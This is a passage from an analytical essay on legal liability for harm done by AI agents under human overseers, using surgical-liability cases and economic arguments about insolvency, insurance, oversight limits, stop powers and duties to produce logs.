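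His warning points to a serious objection to any rule based on control, that it rewards people for having less of it. A manager might avoid finding out how overloaded the overseer is, and she might prefer not to have access to the permission settings. Courts can reduce this problem by counting control that someone could easily have taken, but that makes results less predictable, as it did in *Sparger*. The uncertainty may be worth accepting when $150,000 is at stake, but for a $40 refund the company should simply pay.

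### Five agents or ten

The deployer should remain liable, whoever the overseer is. Otherwise it could use the overseer's liability to escape its own, as some Pennsylvania hospitals used the surgeon's liability to escape theirs. *Beyond master-servant* (2005) argues more generally that organisations are not "passive bystanders", because they ultimately determine whether the people working for them take sensible precautions.

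Suppose, for example, that a company has an overseer with five agents and is considering giving her ten. The extra five would earn the company $50,000 a year. They would also create a 20% chance each year of an accident that costs customers $400,000, an expected harm of $80,000 a year. The company, the overseer and the customers would together be $30,000 a year worse off on average, so the company should not add the agents.

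If only the overseer is liable, the company keeps the $50,000 and adds the agents. She has $20,000 in savings and would lose it all in an accident, so her expected loss is 20% of $20,000, or $4,000 a year. The customers bear the other $76,000 of the expected annual loss.

If the company is liable, adding the agents costs it $30,000 a year on average, so it stays with five and has a reason to look for a safer way to run ten. Suppose an approval step for deletions costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance of the accident from 20% to 5%. The expected harm falls to $20,000, and the company can run ten agents and still gain $15,000 a year on average. If only the overseer were liable, the company would spend $15,000 on the approval step without reducing its own losses.

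An economist might reply that it makes no difference whom the law holds liable, because the overseer will demand higher pay for the risk. If the overseer could pay the full $400,000 and knew the odds of owing it, she would want at least $80,000 more a year. The company would then lose $30,000 by adding the agents, just as if it were liable itself.

| Who is liable | Company's expected gain from adding five agents | What it does |
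|---|---|---|
| Overseer, with no extra pay | $50,000 | Adds them |
| Overseer, who can pay in full and demands $80,000 | −$30,000 | Stays at five |
| Overseer, who has $20,000 and demands $4,000 | $46,000 | Adds them |
| Company | −$30,000 | Stays at five |

Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, accepts the economist's reasoning for employees who can pay every judgment in full, but most employees cannot. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most he can lose. The overseer likewise risks only $20,000, so she would accept that risk for an extra $4,000 a year, or somewhat more if she dislikes risk.

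Insurance does not solve the problem if the supervisor has to buy it herself. Full coverage would cost at least $80,000 a year, more than her $60,000 salary, and would protect only $20,000 of savings. 95% of the premium would cover losses she could never have paid. Shavell shows that people in this position may rationally buy no insurance.

The supervisor may also misjudge the risk. If she has plenty of money but thinks the chance of an accident is 2% when it is really 20%, she will ask for only $8,000, and the company will add the agents and gain $42,000. The company can study accidents across all its teams, while she sees only her own agents. She may have no chance to negotiate if the company adds the agents after she has accepted the job.

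Sykes draws the worrying conclusion that a company may prefer to have someone with few assets bear the risk. He discusses *Smith v. Cities Service Oil Co.*, a 1965 American case in which a petrol station operator poured fuel into a hot carburettor. The fuel caught fire, and he threw the burning can onto a customer, who was severely hurt. He was the station's eleventh operator in less than seven years and had no apparent training as a mechanic. He had little or no insurance and later went bankrupt. The oil company owned the land, the building and the main equipment, and had at one point cut his rent to a dollar a month so that he would keep selling its petrol. The court held that he was an independent contractor, so the company did not have to pay. A company could do much the same with AI agents by hiring freelance overseers and making each contractually responsible for what the agents do.

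If the company always pays, the overseer might become careless. Sykes argues that this depends on how easily an employer can observe an employee's care. When care is easy to observe, the employer can tell her what to do and reward her for doing it. Even when it isn't, the employer can use promotions and the threat of dismissal, which a court cannot. Logs make it easy to see whether an overseer opened a request, but not whether she thought about it, so some risk of carelessness remains. Sykes also leaves out harm that the employer helped to cause. The company decides how many agents she oversees, so the case for its liability is stronger here than in his analysis.

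The example assumes that the company pays whenever its agents do damage. Under ordinary negligence law, it would pay only if a court found that somebody had been careless. Shavell notes that a negligence rule can give a company a strong incentive to take proper care, because it is not liable if it does. But if overloading an overseer does not count as negligence, the company might avoid liability for the decision that did most to cause the accident. One remedy would be to give deployers a duty like the one Pennsylvania's hospitals have, so that running agents without adequate oversight is itself negligence towards the customers.

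### Give separate checks their own owner and record

Someone other than the person in charge can do some checks, as the nurses did when they counted sponges in *Sparger* and *Van Hook*. For AI agents, an equivalent check might be to compare each day's deletions with customers' requests. A company should assign this check to a named person other than the overseer, and record both the result, which was all the record in *Van Hook* showed, and how that person did the check.

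*Addressing the important error of missing surgical items in an operated patient* gives some evidence that separate checks work. In 120 of its cases, staff suspected a missing item while the patient was still in the operating room. An abnormal count prompted the search in 94 of these cases, but staff had wrongly accepted the count as normal in 22.

Counts look much worse in *Retained surgical sponges*, which examined 319 reports of sponges left inside patients. Staff had done a count in 247 of these cases and reported it as correct in 199. As with the Mayo Clinic figures, these reports mostly exclude the sponges that counting caught. In nine of the cases, staff also used an electronic detector, which found the sponge in eight. But in one of those eight, the count had been reported as correct, and staff ignored the alarm. They may have trusted the count too much, in which case the count made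 the detector less useful.

This is the main danger of dividing up the work, because each person may assume that somebody else has found the problem. A California court gave surgeons a blunt answer in the 1930s, which Healio (2014) quotes: a surgeon could not escape liability "by any custom or rule" that made nurses count the sponges. That goes too far for a careful surgeon with no reason to doubt the count. Even in Texas, where *Sparger* ended the captain rule, patients have continued to name surgeons as lead defendants over objects left inside them, according to AORN's *Is a Surgeon Responsible for Retained Objects?*

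An overseer should similarly be able to rely on a separate check until she has reason to doubt it. If the checker is another AI agent, it should preferably use a different model or a simple fixed rule.

### Limit how many agents each overseer has

A company should limit how many agents each person oversees, preferably basing the limit on a test with planted errors. The best support for a limit comes from anaesthesia, where Medicare's payment rules set one and patients seemed to do slightly worse as one doctor covered more rooms.

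Any fixed limit on the number of agents per supervisor will be wrong for some jobs. Tianyi Peng could direct dozens of agents because a computer checked their proofs, whereas one agent that adjusts medication doses might need a person's full attention. A company could also get around a limit of five by having one agent direct twenty others and counting them as one. A better rule would limit how many consequential actions an overseer must review in an hour, and lower that limit when the actions are hard to judge or reverse.

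A government setting the limit would probably know less about each job than the company does. Shavell also argues that under safety regulation in general, a company that obeys the rules does not have to pay for the harm it still causes. A company with exactly the permitted number of agents might still do more damage than the work is worth. Limits are therefore a useful addition to the deployer's liability but a poor replacement for it.

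### Let the overseer refuse and stop work

In *Ales*, the surgeon could have postponed the operation until a nurse was ready to count. An overseer similarly needs the power to refuse more agents and halt the ones she has, without first asking a manager who wants the work finished.

How readily the supervisor stops the agents will depend on what happens to her afterwards. Suppose stopping them for an hour costs the company $2,000, and the accident she fears would cost $150,000. If stopping would prevent the accident, it is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of one is above about 1.3% ($2,000 divided by $150,000). If her manager criticises her for every false alarm, she will probably wait until she is much more certain. The company should therefore not punish her for reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

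But the power to stop work can be held against the person who has it, as Eldad Vered's power to order another sponge count was held against him in Colorado. After any accident, an overseer with a stop button may be told she should have pressed it. It is fair to blame her for not pressing it only if she had a reason to stop the agents at the time.

A stop button is also useless when nobody is watching. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often detects and corrects them afterwards. They point out that some systems act too fast for a person to intervene, so somebody has to define in advance what the system may do. For agents that work overnight, the company should block any irreversible action that nobody has approved. This will delay some harmless work until morning, but that seems better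 than risking the loss of customers' records.

### Make whoever holds the logs explain the harm

In *Ybarra*, the court required the people who had handled an unconscious patient to explain his injury, because he could not. Wilcox describes a related California case, *Summers v. Tice*, in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court allowed him to hold both liable. Customers whose records have disappeared are in a similar position, since they cannot know which agent deleted the records or why. A court could require the company to produce its logs and explain what happened. If the company does neither and has no good reason, the court could assume that it was at fault. The developer should have the same duty for any records that only it holds.

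The overseer should not bear the duty merely because she is closest to the agents, since she may be unable to get the logs herself. The duty should also cover records that a company could reasonably have kept, because otherwise a company could reduce what it has to explain by recording less.

The second *Ybarra* trial shows how such a duty can go wrong. Doctors and nurses who did not know what had happened all had to pay damages. A company may likewise have a complete log and still not understand why its agent accepted a false message. As Manheim and Homewood observe, auditing logs is effective only if the audit can identify what happened. More reviewers help if the first one made a slip, but not if nobody knows enough to recognise the failure.

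The duty to explain should therefore be separate from the duty to pay, as it was in *Roe*, where the hospital explained the cracked containers and won. A company that can show what its agents did and what precautions it took should be able to rebut the assumption that it was careless, even if it cannot explain everything inside the model. If the law makes deployers strictly liable for some harms, the company will have to pay anyway, but the explanation will still help prevent a repeat.

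### The case for one responsible person

All these measures divide responsibility, but a good argument exists for giving it to one person. In an emergency, agents and staff need to know whose instructions to follow. Two overseers might each assume that the other has read the log, and a committee can approve something that no member would approve alone. A single person who must answer for the result also has a reason to object before something goes wrong.

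Hospitals provide some evidence that shared duties can be neglected. In 23 of the 145 cases in the study of missing surgical items, no one on the team reported the case to the hospital's risk managers. The team members may have been busy or afraid of blame, however, and holding one person liable would have made that person more afraid.

The argument justifies giving one person clear authority over the agents, but not making her pay for everything they do. The overseer in the example would lose an average of $4,000 a year by accepting ten agents. If objecting carried even a 10% chance of losing her job, and with it a year's pay of $60,000, it would cost her $6,000 on average. If she cared only about money, making her liable would therefore not be enough to make her object.

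A better candidate for the single responsible person is the executive who decides how many agents the company runs. That executive can hire another overseer or cancel the project, and would have a reason to do so if their bonus depended partly on the agents' safety record. The overseer could still direct the agents alone during her shift. Neither role needs to reduce the company's liability to its customers.

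### Common-enterprise liability and compulsory insurance

Deciding who should pay is harder when agents from several companies work together. In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck proposed that the companies involved in making a driverless car could share liability as a common enterprise. An injured person would not have to prove which company's part had failed. For AI agents, this could let customers collect from the deployer or any of the developers, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

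This would help most when one company's agent misleads another's, and it protects customers if one of the companies goes bankrupt. It also resembles what Pennsylvania did in *Tonsic*, where the surgeon and the hospital could both be liable for the same assistant. But a careful company may have to pay for a careless one, and sharing losses can weaken each company's reasons to prevent harm. Suppose three companies split every loss equally, and one could spend $30,000 to prevent $60,000 of expected harm. The precaution is worth taking, but it would save that company only $20,000, so the company has no financial reason to take it. The companies could contract to share the cost of precautions, or to charge losses to whoever caused them, but this is difficult if they rarely work together or cannot tell what caused an accident. The overseer should not count as a member of the enterprise, because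 she has no share in its profits.

Compulsory insurance deals with a different problem: the deployer itself may not have enough money to cover an accident. If the company with ten agents has only $100,000, that is the most it can lose in the $400,000 accident. Its expected loss from the extra agents is then $20,000 a year, so it will add them to earn $50,000. If the law makes it insure the full loss, a fair premium for the extra agents is $80,000, and it will stay at five.

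Insurance can also make a company more or less careful. Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer could inspect an AI agent's permissions and give a discount for an approval step. Checking whether the overseer reads what she approves would be much harder. Insurers may also set the wrong prices at first because they have few past claims to learn from.

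Shavell warns that such requirements can keep some businesses with few assets out of worthwhile activities. A freelance bookkeeper with two agents that draft emails should not need the same insurance as a company whose agents delete records. The requirement could instead depend on how much damage the agents could do, which would also give companies a reason to limit their agents' permissions.

For a single company running its own agents, compulsory insurance seems more useful than common-enterprise liability, since customers already know whom to sue and mainly need that company to be able to pay. When several companies' agents interact, the two could be combined. Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles offers a partial model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the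 manufacturer. A similar rule for AI agents would let customers recover their losses without having to blame the overseer, and would leave disputes about fault to companies that can afford them.
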